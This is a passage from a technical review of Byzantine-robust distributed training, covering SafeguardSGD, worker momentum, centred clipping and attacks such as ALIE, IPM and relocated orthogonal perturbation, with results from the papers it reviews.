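1. For each worker, the server measures the distance from its total to every worker's total, including its own, and notes the sixth smallest of the ten.
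2. The worker with the lowest such distance, S, becomes the median worker.
3. The server removes any worker whose total is at least 1.5 times S from the median worker's, or 7.5 if that is larger.

The minimum of 7.5 would still have to be set again for a different network, because it was chosen to suit the size of this network's gradients at the start of training.

The most serious practical objection to SafeguardSGD is that it uses a worker's gradient before removing the worker, so every attacker can get one vector of any size into the model. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The attackers sent random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 10⁸, beginning either in the first round or in round 2,000. At the test's step size of 0.1, one such update changes a typical parameter by about two million. SafeguardSGD removed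 the attackers immediately afterwards, but the model never recovered. Centred clipping, which limits how far any vector can pull the average, withstood the attack even without momentum.

The theorem does not cover this attack, because it assumes that Byzantine vectors, like honest ones, lie within V of the true gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality, since the server can add a separate check that easily catches any vector more than 2V from the majority. The 2018 algorithm already had such a check and applied it before updating the model. The check would catch vectors as large as those in the test, even with a very rough estimate of V. But neither paper reports an experiment with the added check, and the later algorithm as printed does not include it.

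Karimireddy and colleagues also consider permanent exclusion risky, because a server that excludes an honest worker by mistake loses that worker for the rest of training. Periodically readmitting all workers avoids this, but the results then depend on the length of the window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested that version only against ALIE, with resets every three or six epochs, and it kept its accuracy.

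### A test on fire detection

Most of these results come from standard image collections, but in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (September 2026), Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues applied SafeguardSGD to cameras that detect indoor fires. They assembled 18,790 images from eight public sources and divided the training images among five workers, one of them malicious. The workers trained only the last two layers of a ready-made image network, about 328,000 parameters. SafeguardSGD's windows were 10 and 30 rounds.

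Three of the attacks were overt: reversing the gradient, enlarging it, and adding random noise. The other two, stealth-flip and IPM with ε = 0.1, were meant to be hard to notice. In stealth-flip, the malicious worker sent its own gradient reduced by a fraction α. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without fire, in per cent over three runs.

| Attack | Krum | Centred clipping | SafeguardSGD | Round of exclusion |
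|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.13 | not reported | 95.75 | none |
| Reversed gradient | 96.01 | 95.01 | 95.53 | 3.0 |
| Enlarged gradient | 96.09 | 96.67 | 95.71 | 2.0 |
| Random noise | 96.10 | 95.64 | 95.46 | 1.0 |
| Stealth-flip, α = 0.5 | 95.43 | 95.28 | 95.50 | 16.7 |
| IPM, ε = 0.1 | 95.94 | 95.39 | 95.45 | 6.3 |

SafeguardSGD found the malicious worker under all five attacks, and found it sooner when the attack was cruder. Under the stealth-flip attack, it excluded the worker at round 28 for α = 0.3 and at round 10 for α = 0.8. It never excluded the worker when α was 0.2 or less, but accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the result without an attack. Krum, which never excludes workers, selected the malicious update in about 35% of rounds when α was between 0.4 and 0.5.

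Exclusion did not make the model more accurate, though. Krum did better than SafeguardSGD in every row except stealth-flip, where the difference was 0.07 points. The attacks were too weak to separate the defences. A halved gradient still points the right way, and when one worker in five sends one, a plain average keeps about 90% of its length. Under IPM with ε = 0.1 it keeps 78%. Argyrou and colleagues did not report plain averaging under attack, so the study does not show how much harm the attacks would have done without a defence.

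They also tested a version without a fixed server, in which the workers take turns combining the gradients and pass the accumulated totals to the next worker. The malicious worker was excluded at almost the same round as before, but under IPM it served as coordinator once before that. A coordinator could falsify the totals, but none of the five attacks did this.

The study gives no rate of false exclusions. There were apparently none in the rotating version without an attack, because all five workers took exactly 20 turns and only workers still on the list could take one. The study gives no such counts for the runs with an attacker. In all of these runs the workers had similar data, which makes it easier to avoid excluding an honest one.

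## Momentum computed by the workers (2020–2026)

In SafeguardSGD, the server keeps a record of every worker and must decide which ones to exclude. Worker momentum also uses past gradients, but the server needs no such record and excludes no workers. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients, and the server then applies a per-round filter such as the median.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed computing momentum at the workers as a defence in the preprint *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020). Later that year, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the limit on permutation-invariant algorithms does not apply to this method.

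### How averaging narrows the honest spread

In each round:

1. The server sends the current parameters to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient g and updates its momentum, m = (1 − β)g + βm, where the m on the right is the vector from the round before. It sends the new m.
3. The server combines the n vectors with a robust rule and moves the parameters a step against the result.

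Byzantine workers can skip the averaging and still send any vector in any round. But the honest vectors become closer together, so a bias must be smaller to stay hidden among them.

Written out, an honest worker's momentum is

m(t) = (1 − β) · (g(t) + βg(t−1) + β²g(t−2) + …)

The weights add up to 1, so if the true gradient stays the same, the momentum has the same mean as a fresh gradient. The sampling errors of different rounds are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by its squared weight:

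(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

ALIE's shift is z times the spread of whatever the honest workers send, so the shift shrinks by the same factor as the spread. The last column of the table shows the result for the quadratic loss used earlier, with z = 1 and a server that runs Krum and always selects the attackers' vector.

| β | Honest spread | Average age of the gradients, in rounds | Excess loss, in units of σ²/μ |
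|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 9 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 99 | 0.0025 |

An attacker that kept its old shift of 1σ would now be 4.4 standard deviations from the mean of the honest workers' momentum at β = 0.9, and 14 at β = 0.99.

The two worlds from the proof about permutation-invariant algorithms show why the limit does not apply to worker momentum. With fresh gradients, the median is μx in both worlds, although the true gradient in the honest world is μx − 0.18σ. Suppose instead that the 205 workers send momentum with β = 0.99 and the model stays fixed for several hundred rounds. By then, every worker in the honest world has averaged in its share of the rare large gradients, so the vectors scatter around μx − 0.18σ with a spread of 0.07σ, and the median is close to the true gradient. In the attacked world, 164 honest workers still send exactly μx, so the median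 is still μx, which is the true gradient in that world.

If the server's rule is a plain average, worker momentum and server momentum give the same update, because the two averages can be taken in either order. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* starts from the observation that this equivalence fails for robust rules. A server that takes the median before averaging over time applies it to fresh gradients, whose spread has not yet been reduced.

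Momentum makes each worker's message lag behind the current model. At β = 0.99 the weighted average age of the gradients in a message is 99 rounds, and the model has moved since they were computed. Momentum also takes time to reduce noise. If each worker's first message is its first gradient, as in the theorem below, that gradient's noise fades gradually. At β = 0.99 the spread among honest workers' messages is still 0.37σ after 100 rounds and takes about 300 to fall below 0.1σ, so an attacker has more room to bias the result early in training.

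Many software libraries omit the factor 1 − β and compute m = g + βm. This makes every vector 10 times as long at β = 0.9 and 100 times as long at β = 0.99. The two versions are equivalent only if the step size is divided by the same factor.

### Noise relative to the gradient

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault based their argument on the variance of the honest vectors divided by the squared length of their mean, a ratio on which Krum's guarantee depends.

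The workers use the version of momentum without the factor 1 − β. At β = 0.9, its variance is 5.3 times that of a fresh gradient. But if the true gradient keeps the same direction and length, the mean becomes 10 times as long, so the ratio of the variance to the squared length of the mean falls to 1/19 of its value for a fresh gradient. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, Krum's guarantee then holds wherever the true gradient is more than about 2.5 times as long as the typical error in an honest worker's fresh gradient, instead of 11 times.

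How much the mean grows depends on the path that the model takes. The squared length of a sum of gradients includes the inner products between gradients from different rounds, and the preprint collects these in a term that measures the "straightness" of the path. The possibilities for β = 0.9 are easy to work out:

- If successive true gradients point the same way, the noise shrinks 4.4-fold relative to the gradient.
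- If each is at right angles to all the others, the inner products are zero and momentum gains nothing.
- If they reverse in every round, as when the model jumps back and forth across a narrow valley, the true gradients mostly cancel and the noise becomes 4.4 times larger relative to what is left.

Momentum should therefore help most on long, fairly straight stretches of the path, and least near a minimum, where the path curves. Unfortunately, ALIE and IPM are most effective near a minimum, where gradients are small. Smaller steps reduce this problem because the true gradient then changes more slowly from round to round.

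The published version, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), compares momentum at the workers with the usual placement at the server. The experiments cover ALIE, IPM and six defences in 736 configurations, each run five times. In every case where an attack had lowered the best accuracy reached during training by at least 20%, moving momentum to the workers raised that accuracy. In more than 60% of these cases, it recovered at least 20%.

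So in up to four cases out of ten the gain was smaller than that. In the preprint, which covered 88 configurations, 440 runs and three defences, worker momentum clearly failed to help Krum against IPM when the number of attackers was at its largest.

The earlier estimate for Krum suggests why. With 11 attackers out of 25 and ε = 0.1, Krum selects the reversed vector when the gradient is shorter than about three times the error in an honest worker's vector. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces that error, which lowers the limit to about 0.7 times the error of a fresh gradient. The attack still works, but only once the gradient is shorter than this lower limit.

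### The convergence theorem

The ratio argument concerns a single round, and Karimireddy and colleagues pointed out that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had given no guarantee for training as a whole. Their own theorem gives one, assuming that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, that honest gradients are correct on average with variance at most σ², and that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. The loss does not need to be convex.

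It also requires the output of the server's rule to be close to the honest mean. If the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is at most ρ², the expected squared distance between the output and the honest mean must be at most cδρ², for some constant c. This error must therefore be zero when there are no attackers (δ = 0). The unmodified median and Krum don't meet this requirement, because their output can differ from the mean even when every worker is honest.

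Under these conditions, with suitable settings, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

leaving out L, c, the initial loss and terms that shrink faster.

Because of the factor σ²/T, the bound keeps falling as training continues, and it halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The 1/n term comes from averaging over the workers, and without attackers it gives the best possible rate for SGD. The δ term comes from the attackers, and adding workers does not lower it if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same bound takes six times as many rounds as it would without attackers. With 250 workers and the same δ, the bracket is 0.204, which reduces that number of rounds by only 15%.

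Like the earlier guarantees of a short gradient, this one does not rule out that training ends at a poor model.

### Why β has to approach 1

For any fixed β, the spread among honest workers' momentum vectors stops shrinking once the average reaches its steady state. At β = 0.9 it remains 0.23σ for the rest of training, and an attacker can keep hiding a bias of that order. On the quadratic loss, the damage is 19 times smaller than without momentum, but bringing it down to zero requires moving β closer to 1 as the planned training run gets longer.

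The theorem therefore makes 1 − β proportional to 1/√T. For example, if c is 1, the initial excess loss multiplied by L equals σ², and there are again 25 workers with δ = 0.2, the formula gives β ≈ 0.965 for 10,000 rounds and 0.9965 for a million.

The theorem sets 1 − β = 8Lγ, so the step size γ shrinks along with 1 − β, which keeps the lag's effect small. The gradients in the average are about 1/(1 − β) rounds old, and in that time the model moves about γ/(1 − β) = 1/(8L) times the length of a typical update vector. The gradient changes by at most L times that distance, so the error from the lag is at most about an eighth of the update vector's length. Raising β without lowering γ could push the error above this bound.

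The settings also depend on the attackers. In the theorem's formula, the step size γ decreases and β increases as δ grows, and the paper's discussion recommends the same. But in the expression printed beside that recommendation, both γ and 1 − β increase with δ, which appears to be a mistake.

In 2022, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues put robust rules and worker momentum into one general framework in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. They objected that earlier proofs relied on unusual assumptions about the noise, for example that it vanishes during training.

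### Correcting the lag

Karimireddy and colleagues also adapted a technique called momentum-based variance reduction, which adds a correction for the model's latest move. Each honest worker sends

d(t) = (1 − β) · g(t) + β · (d(t−1) + g(t) − g′(t))

where g(t) is the gradient at the current parameters and g′(t) is the gradient at the previous ones, both computed on the same images. Their difference estimates how the true gradient has changed since the last round. Because the sample is the same, most of the noise cancels. Adding the difference to the old average brings it up to date, so the average is correct in expectation and no longer lags behind.

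The corrected version of momentum allows a much longer average for the same step size, and the bound on the average squared gradient falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds. To reduce the average squared gradient by a factor of 100, ordinary momentum needs up to 10,000 times as many rounds and the corrected version up to 1,000 times as many. However, each worker must compute two gradients per round. The proof also assumes that the gradient on each sample changes smoothly, whereas the proof for ordinary momentum assumes this only of the true gradient. The experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues used ordinary momentum, so they did not test whether the faster rate shows up in training.

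### Tests on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers, each using 32 images per round. They compared β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 under five rules: Krum, the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. The attackers used ALIE, IPM with ε = 0.1, swapped labels, or gradients with the wrong sign.

Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under all the rules, and the improvement was greatest against ALIE and IPM. The larger β made the results more stable. Centred clipping did best in nearly every test, and with momentum it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The results appear as training curves from at least two runs each, so small differences between the rules mean little.

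The IPM experiments used 11 Byzantine workers. For the other attacks, the main text again gives 5 and the appendix 11. The size of the ALIE shift already suggested 11. The comparison run without attackers also suggests 11, because it used 14 workers, which is 25 minus 11. If 11 is correct, momentum remained effective with 44% of the workers attacking.

### Larger batches and updates of fixed length

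Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, found worker momentum much less effective on the same network and dataset. They used eight workers, three of them Byzantine, with β = 0.9 and the usual 32 images per worker. Without attackers, accuracy was between 91% and 93% under all four rules they tried. Under ALIE, it fell to 73% with centred clipping, 63% with the geometric median, 39% with Krum and 33% with the median.

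An alternative to averaging over rounds is to average over more images within each round. Using 512 images per worker instead of 32 cuts the spread among honest workers' gradients to a quarter, without any lag. But for the same total computation, the model gets only a sixteenth as many updates, which in this study meant about 2,000 instead of 31,000.

Yang and colleagues used the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues to find the batch size that gives the lowest bound for a fixed total number of gradients. This batch size increases with δ. Their experiments followed the same pattern. Without attackers, 32 images per worker gave the best accuracy under every rule. With one attacker, the best size was 128 for three of the rules and 512 for Krum, and with three attackers it was between 256 and 1,024.

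Yang and colleagues also had the server divide the aggregated vector by its length, so the length of every step equals the step size. They borrowed this normalization from methods for training with very large batches. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, with three attackers. For each entry, they tried eight initial step sizes and reported the best result.

| Attack | Images per worker | Fixed-length steps | Krum | Geometric median | Median | Centred clipping |
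|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 32 | no | 38.6 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 72.8 |
| ALIE | 32 | yes | 43.5 | 69.5 | 61.3 | 78.5 |
| ALIE | 512 | no | 83.4 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| ALIE | 512 | yes | 85.1 | 89.1 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| IPM | 32 | no | 10.0 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| IPM | 32 | yes | 10.0 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 89.0 |
| IPM | 512 | no | 10.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| IPM | 512 | yes | 10.0 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 89.3 |

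The larger batch provides most of the protection against ALIE. It lowers accuracy by 4 to 5 points when nobody attacks, but ALIE then lowers it by only another 1 to 4 points.

Against IPM, fixed-length steps matter more for the geometric median and centred clipping, and the larger batch on its own made the median worse. Fixed-length steps probably help because, under these rules, IPM with a small ε mainly shortens the aggregate without reversing it, as it does with a plain average, and dividing by the length undoes the shortening. This can't help Krum, because the vector it returns points the wrong way. Krum stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing, in all four tests. It had also failed against IPM in the preprint by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault.

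I would not read the 32-image results as a verdict on momentum in general, since Yang and colleagues used only β = 0.9.

At β = 0.99, the spread among honest workers would have been another 3.2 times smaller, nearly the reduction the larger batch gives, but with a much longer lag. They also compared their method with Byz-VR-MARINA, a variance-reduction method that occasionally computes gradients on all of a worker's data. Fixed-length steps with momentum did significantly better when the workers had similar data, despite Byz-VR-MARINA's faster theoretical convergence rate.

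### Compressed messages and steeper losses

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps the honest workers' averaging and changes other parts of the method. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) avoid sending a full vector in every round. Each worker averages its gradients to get a momentum, then averages that momentum as well. The server stores a copy of each worker's latest estimate, and the worker sends corrections only for the few entries that have changed most.

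Li and colleagues prove that averaging twice roughly halves the variance when β is close to 1. At β = 0.9, the spread among honest workers falls from 0.23σ to 0.16σ, but the average age of the gradients doubles from 9 rounds to 18. A single average with β = 0.95 has almost the same spread and an average age of 19 rounds, so the lower variance alone is not a reason to average twice. The more useful result is that compression does not worsen the convergence rate. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε, or 1/ε³ with variance reduction, which matches the two theorems of Karimireddy and colleagues for uncompressed vectors.

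The usual smoothness assumption, that a constant L limits how fast the gradient changes, can also fail. For a loss such as x⁴, the gradient changes faster the further the model is from the minimum, so no single L works everywhere. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) let this limit grow linearly with the length of the gradient. They combine worker momentum with fixed-length steps, so that a very long gradient can't move the model too far in one step.

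When all workers have similar data, their bound on the gradient's length falls to zero in proportion to T^(−1/4). The squared length therefore falls as T^(−1/2), the same order as before. Their condition on the server's rule also covers the median and the geometric median, which the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues does not.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. On MNIST, with different digits on different workers and reversed gradients from the attackers, it reached 86% accuracy. Momentum without fixed-length steps reached 77% to 79%, or 82% with a shrinking step size. Under the other two attacks on MNIST, the methods did about equally well. They also trained a small language model with 0.4 million parameters on Shakespeare's text. Under ALIE, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character) was 10.6 to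 10.7, compared with more than 60 for an untrained model. On MNIST, they varied β only with reversed gradients and the geometric median, and values from 0.9 to 0.99 beat all the smaller ones.

### Byzantine-robust Muon

Muon is a recent optimiser for neural networks, popular for training language models. It treats the momentum for each layer as a matrix and replaces it with a nearby orthogonal one, which makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines Muon with worker momentum. The workers send momentum as before, and the server aggregates it with a robust rule before making the result orthogonal.

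Their convergence bound contains the noise factor √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) from the table at the start of this section. It also contains a term for lasting differences between the workers' data. Momentum does not reduce this term, because averaging a worker's gradients over time does not remove that worker's bias.

Malinovsky and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and β = 0.9. The workers had very different mixtures of classes. The server averaged the vectors in pairs and took the geometric median of these averages. Muon had the highest accuracy under all five attacks, including ALIE and IPM. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten classes, in per cent, without an attack and under an attack that adapts to the training.

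| Update | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length steps | 49.0 | 30.4 |
| Signs of the entries only | 54.3 | 41.3 |
| Muon | 88.0 | 74.0 |

Most of this advantage comes from faster learning. The other methods were more than 30 points behind even without attackers, so they had not learned much in 500 rounds. A fairer test started two methods from the same trained model and ran both for another 200 rounds. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4%, and a version that only fixed the length of each layer's update reached 90.8%. Strong reversed gradients lowered these to 85.0% and 82.4%. Muon therefore lost 1.9 points less than the other version, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.3. Under a second attack the difference was 0.8 points, and the interval included zero.

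They also checked how much the robust rule contributed. Under the milder attacks, averaging the pairs did as well as or better than taking their geometric median. The geometric median helped only when the attacker could test four candidate vectors against it in each round and choose among them. Under that attack, plain averaging fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, and the geometric median from 88.1% to 36.5%.

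## Centred clipping and the attack designed against it (2020–2022)

Worker momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, but the server still needs a rule for combining them. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a new rule, centred clipping, in the same paper as their theorem on momentum. They wanted an alternative to the median, the geometric median and Krum because these rules can fail even when every worker is honest.

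### Failures without an attacker

Suppose an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. The median and Krum always return one of the submitted values, so they are off by 1 however many workers there are. A plain average is typically off by 0.2 with 25 workers and by 0.02 with 2,501. The median's errors are positive as often as negative, so they act as noise, and smaller steps reduce their effect.

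Lopsided noise is worse because it makes the median wrong in the same direction every time. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values above 1 with probability density 3/x⁴, which have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. With many workers the median settles at 1.26, a constant bias of 0.28 standard deviations. On the quadratic loss used earlier, this bias causes an excess loss of about 0.04σ²/μ, ten times the figure from the two-world proof, even though no worker has attacked. Krum tends to pick a value from the densest region, so it returns a value near 1.1 if the server is set to tolerate nearly half the workers being Byzantine.

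The imbalanced MNIST test described earlier shows a similar failure on real images, which centred clipping avoided.

Karimireddy and colleagues say that the median, one of the older rules, may be good enough with large batches on standard image tasks, where the noise is close to normal. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where a few gradients can be much larger than the rest.

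### What a robust aggregator should guarantee

Classical robust statisticians mainly studied how many bad values an estimator can withstand before its output becomes arbitrarily large. Karimireddy and colleagues also wanted the error to shrink as the number of attackers falls. They call an aggregator robust if it meets the condition from the momentum theorem, a squared error of at most cδρ², for every Byzantine fraction δ up to some maximum. As before, ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and c is a constant. If all honest workers agree, ρ is zero and the aggregator must return exactly their value.

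The median fails this test in the ±1 example. There ρ² is 2, so the permitted squared error is 2cδ, which approaches zero as δ does. The median's squared error stays near 1, so no constant c satisfies the bound for every δ.

### One step of clipping

Centred clipping starts from a reference point v. The server measures how far each vector xᵢ is from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and averages:

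new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here is one step in two dimensions, with v = (1, 1), τ = 2 and one Byzantine worker out of five.

| Worker | Vector sent | Difference from v | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Honest | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Honest | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) |
| Honest | (3.4, 2.8) | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 | (1.6, 1.2) |
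| Byzantine | (−29, −39) | (−30, −40) | 50 | (−1.2, −1.6) |

The clipped differences average (0.48, 0.32), so the output is (1.48, 1.32). The honest mean is (2.1, 1.95), and a plain average of all five vectors would be (−4.12, −6.24). The Byzantine worker can move the output by at most τ/n = 0.4, whatever it sends. Clipping shortens the fourth honest worker's difference from v by a third but keeps its direction, whereas Krum would have discarded that worker's vector unless it had selected that vector as its output.

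The server can repeat the step from the new point, and here a second step gives (1.67, 1.45). According to *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), many repetitions give the plain average when τ is very large, and the result approaches the geometric median as τ approaches zero. With intermediate values of τ, nearby vectors affect the result as they would in an average, and distant ones as they would in a median.

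A step takes time proportional to n, while Krum has to compare every pair of vectors.

### The previous aggregate as memory

By default, the server uses the previous round's aggregate as v and takes only one step. This works if the honest mean changes little between rounds. Worker momentum helps because, at β = 0.9, each honest vector retains nine tenths of the previous round's vector. The server needs to store only one vector, whereas SafeguardSGD stores totals for every worker.

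The choice of radius involves a trade-off. A small τ shortens honest vectors and so biases their average, by an amount of order (ρ² + B²)/τ, where B² limits the expected squared error of the starting point. A large τ gives the attackers more room, and they can move the result by about δτ. The two errors are equal when

τ = √((ρ² + B²)/δ)

and the squared error is then of order δ(ρ² + B²). If the starting point is already good, meaning that B is no larger than ρ, this is of order δρ², as the definition requires. A single step is therefore enough. With the constants from the proof, the squared distance from the expected honest vector is at most 30δρ².

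### The distance between proof and practice

From an arbitrary starting point, the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues says that after l steps the expected squared error is at most

3 · (9.7δ)^l · (initial squared error) + 4000δρ²

for δ up to 0.1. At δ = 0.1 each step reduces the first term by only 3%, and beyond about 0.103 the term would grow. The second term allows an error 20 times as large as ρ at δ = 0.1. They did not try to optimise these constants and expected that better ones were possible. But *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), which adapted the analysis to fixed instead of random vectors, still needed δ ≤ 0.1 and had a constant of 8,000, partly because it measures the spread differently.

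The experiments went far beyond this range, with 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 in the IPM test, or δ = 0.44. They also used a simpler procedure than the theorem. When the starting point is arbitrary, the proof randomly divides the workers into two groups. It uses two thirds of them to find a good starting point and the remaining third to take the final step, which keeps the starting point independent of the vectors in that step. In practice the server uses all the workers at once. With worker momentum, the current vectors and the previous aggregate also share old gradients, so they are not independent.

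The radius used in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. For δ = 0.1 and B = ρ, the formula in the proof gives τ of about 10.5ρ, but the server does not know ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed τ of 100, multiplied by 1 − β when the workers sent normalised momentum. They also tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three or five steps, without momentum, and the final accuracy hardly changed. This may be weaker evidence about clipping than it seems, because a radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing sent in an ALIE or IPM attack. That leaves plain averaging, which had already done better than several filters against both attacks.

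### An attack on the reference point

The reference point that makes one clipping step sufficient is the last aggregate, which is also public. The server sends out the model in every round, so workers can recover the last aggregate by dividing the difference between two successive models by the step size. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses this, called relocated orthogonal perturbation.

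Attackers using ALIE or IPM choose their vectors relative to the current honest mean, but the server clips relative to the previous aggregate. Suppose the clipping radius τ is 1, the honest mean is 2 away from the previous aggregate, and the attackers add a bias of length 1 to the honest mean, at right angles to the difference between the two. Their vector is then 2.24 from the previous aggregate, and clipping reduces the bias to 0.45. If they add the same bias to the previous aggregate instead, their vector is exactly 1 away and clipping leaves it unchanged. The server clips the next round's vectors relative to the resulting aggregate, so the bias carries over.

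Clipping also ignores a vector's direction and considers only its distance from the reference point. The attackers choose a bias roughly at right angles to the recent direction of training. Momentum keeps that direction nearly constant, so the bias also points nearly the same way each round and its effects add up. Comparing angles with the reference point would not necessarily reveal the attack, since the attackers' vectors were closer in direction to the reference than the honest average was.

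Özfatura and colleagues separately tested whether a steady direction matters. Under ordinary ALIE without momentum, the biases in successive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When the attackers reversed the sign of the bias in every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally. Each shift was as large as before, so this is direct evidence that ALIE does its damage through shifts that accumulate over many rounds.

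### How much accuracy the attack cost

The main experiments had 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and each result is the average of five runs. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ResNet-20 with similar data on all workers.

| Rule | Attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | ALIE | 40.7 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | Relocated | 20.3 | 39.8 | 64.8 |
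| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | ALIE | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | Relocated | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Geometric median | ALIE | 31.9 | 32.3 | 72.3 |
| Geometric median | Relocated | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | ALIE | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Trimmed mean | Relocated | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |

With τ = 1 and β = 0.99, ALIE barely reduced the accuracy of centred clipping, but the new attack reduced it by more than 35 points. Under IPM with ε = 0.2, accuracy was 85.8%. Momentum gives less protection against the new attack because the size of its bias does not depend on how much the honest workers' updates vary, whereas the size of ALIE's shift does.

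The trimmed mean withstood the new attack better than centred clipping at every β, but still lost about 20 points at β = 0.99. It has no reference point to exploit, so relocation cannot explain all of the attack's effect. In another experiment, the attackers placed the same sideways bias around the current honest mean, and centred clipping reached 63.6% at β = 0.9 and 59.3% at β = 0.99. Moving the bias to the reference point lowered these to 46.2% and 49.3%. Runs with one weak attacker reached about 87%, so the steady sideways push caused more than half of the loss and relocation caused the rest.

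The attackers in the main tests could see all the honest gradients, but this access was hardly necessary. A version of the attack that used only what the server broadcasts still cut accuracy to 40% at β = 0.9 and 57% at β = 0.99.

The attack also needed few Byzantine workers. The next table gives the accuracy of centred clipping, with τ = 1 and β = 0.99, for different numbers of Byzantine workers out of 25.

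| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 86.7 | 86.8 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Relocated | 85.1 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 48.9 | 45.8 | 32.1 | 25.0 |

The ALIE row is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Karimireddy and colleagues, who used the same network and, after scaling, the same radius. They reported accuracy close to that of training without attackers. This matches the figure for five attackers here, but several details of their ALIE test suggest that they used 11. If they did, the two papers' results conflict on how well centred clipping resists ALIE when nearly half the workers attack.

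On CIFAR-100, with five attackers, τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the relocated attack reduced accuracy to 19%, compared with 59% under ALIE. The attack again did less damage on an easier task, Fashion-MNIST, where the model still reached 84%, about 7 points below its accuracy under ALIE.

These results are evidence against using centred clipping with a fixed radius and a public reference point, as the original experiments did. They don't contradict the theorem, which allows much larger errors and assumes a radius matched to the spread among honest workers.

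### A less predictable reference point

As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping, which changes the reference point several times within a round:

1. The server sorts the workers by the angle between their vectors and the previous aggregate, and divides the sorted list into clusters.
2. It forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. Byzantine workers that send similar vectors tend to fall in the same cluster, so they end up in different groups.
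3. It averages the first group's vectors, clips this average around the previous aggregate, and uses the result as the reference point for the next group.
4. It continues until it has used every group.

With 25 workers in groups of three, that takes nine steps. The attackers do not know which group they will join, so they cannot place a vector precisely relative to the reference point the server will use for it. Averaging within a group also dilutes a single attacker's vector.

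In the CIFAR-10 tests, the new rule improved accuracy under all the attacks, and at β = 0.9 accuracy was close to that without attackers. A variant that clips twice fully restored accuracy under the relocated attack but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the others. ALIE is still difficult to defend against, because its vectors can spread over several clusters, which can put more than one attacker in a group. The paper therefore recommends combining the rule with momentum.

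Random grouping only partly hides the reference point from attackers. The first group is still clipped around the public reference point, and each step moves that point by at most τ, so the attackers know roughly where it will be. The tests used attacks designed for other rules, and an attack designed for random grouping might do more damage.

### Choosing the radius and the reference point

A small radius can also harm training without any attack. Özfatura and colleagues tested centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99 on workers that had different mixtures of classes. Even with no attackers, it did worse than the other rules on MNIST and failed to converge on CIFAR-10. They suggest that high momentum and a tiny radius together make the model learn too slowly. The earlier finding that the radius hardly matters came from tests without momentum in which workers had similar data, so it does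 not apply here.

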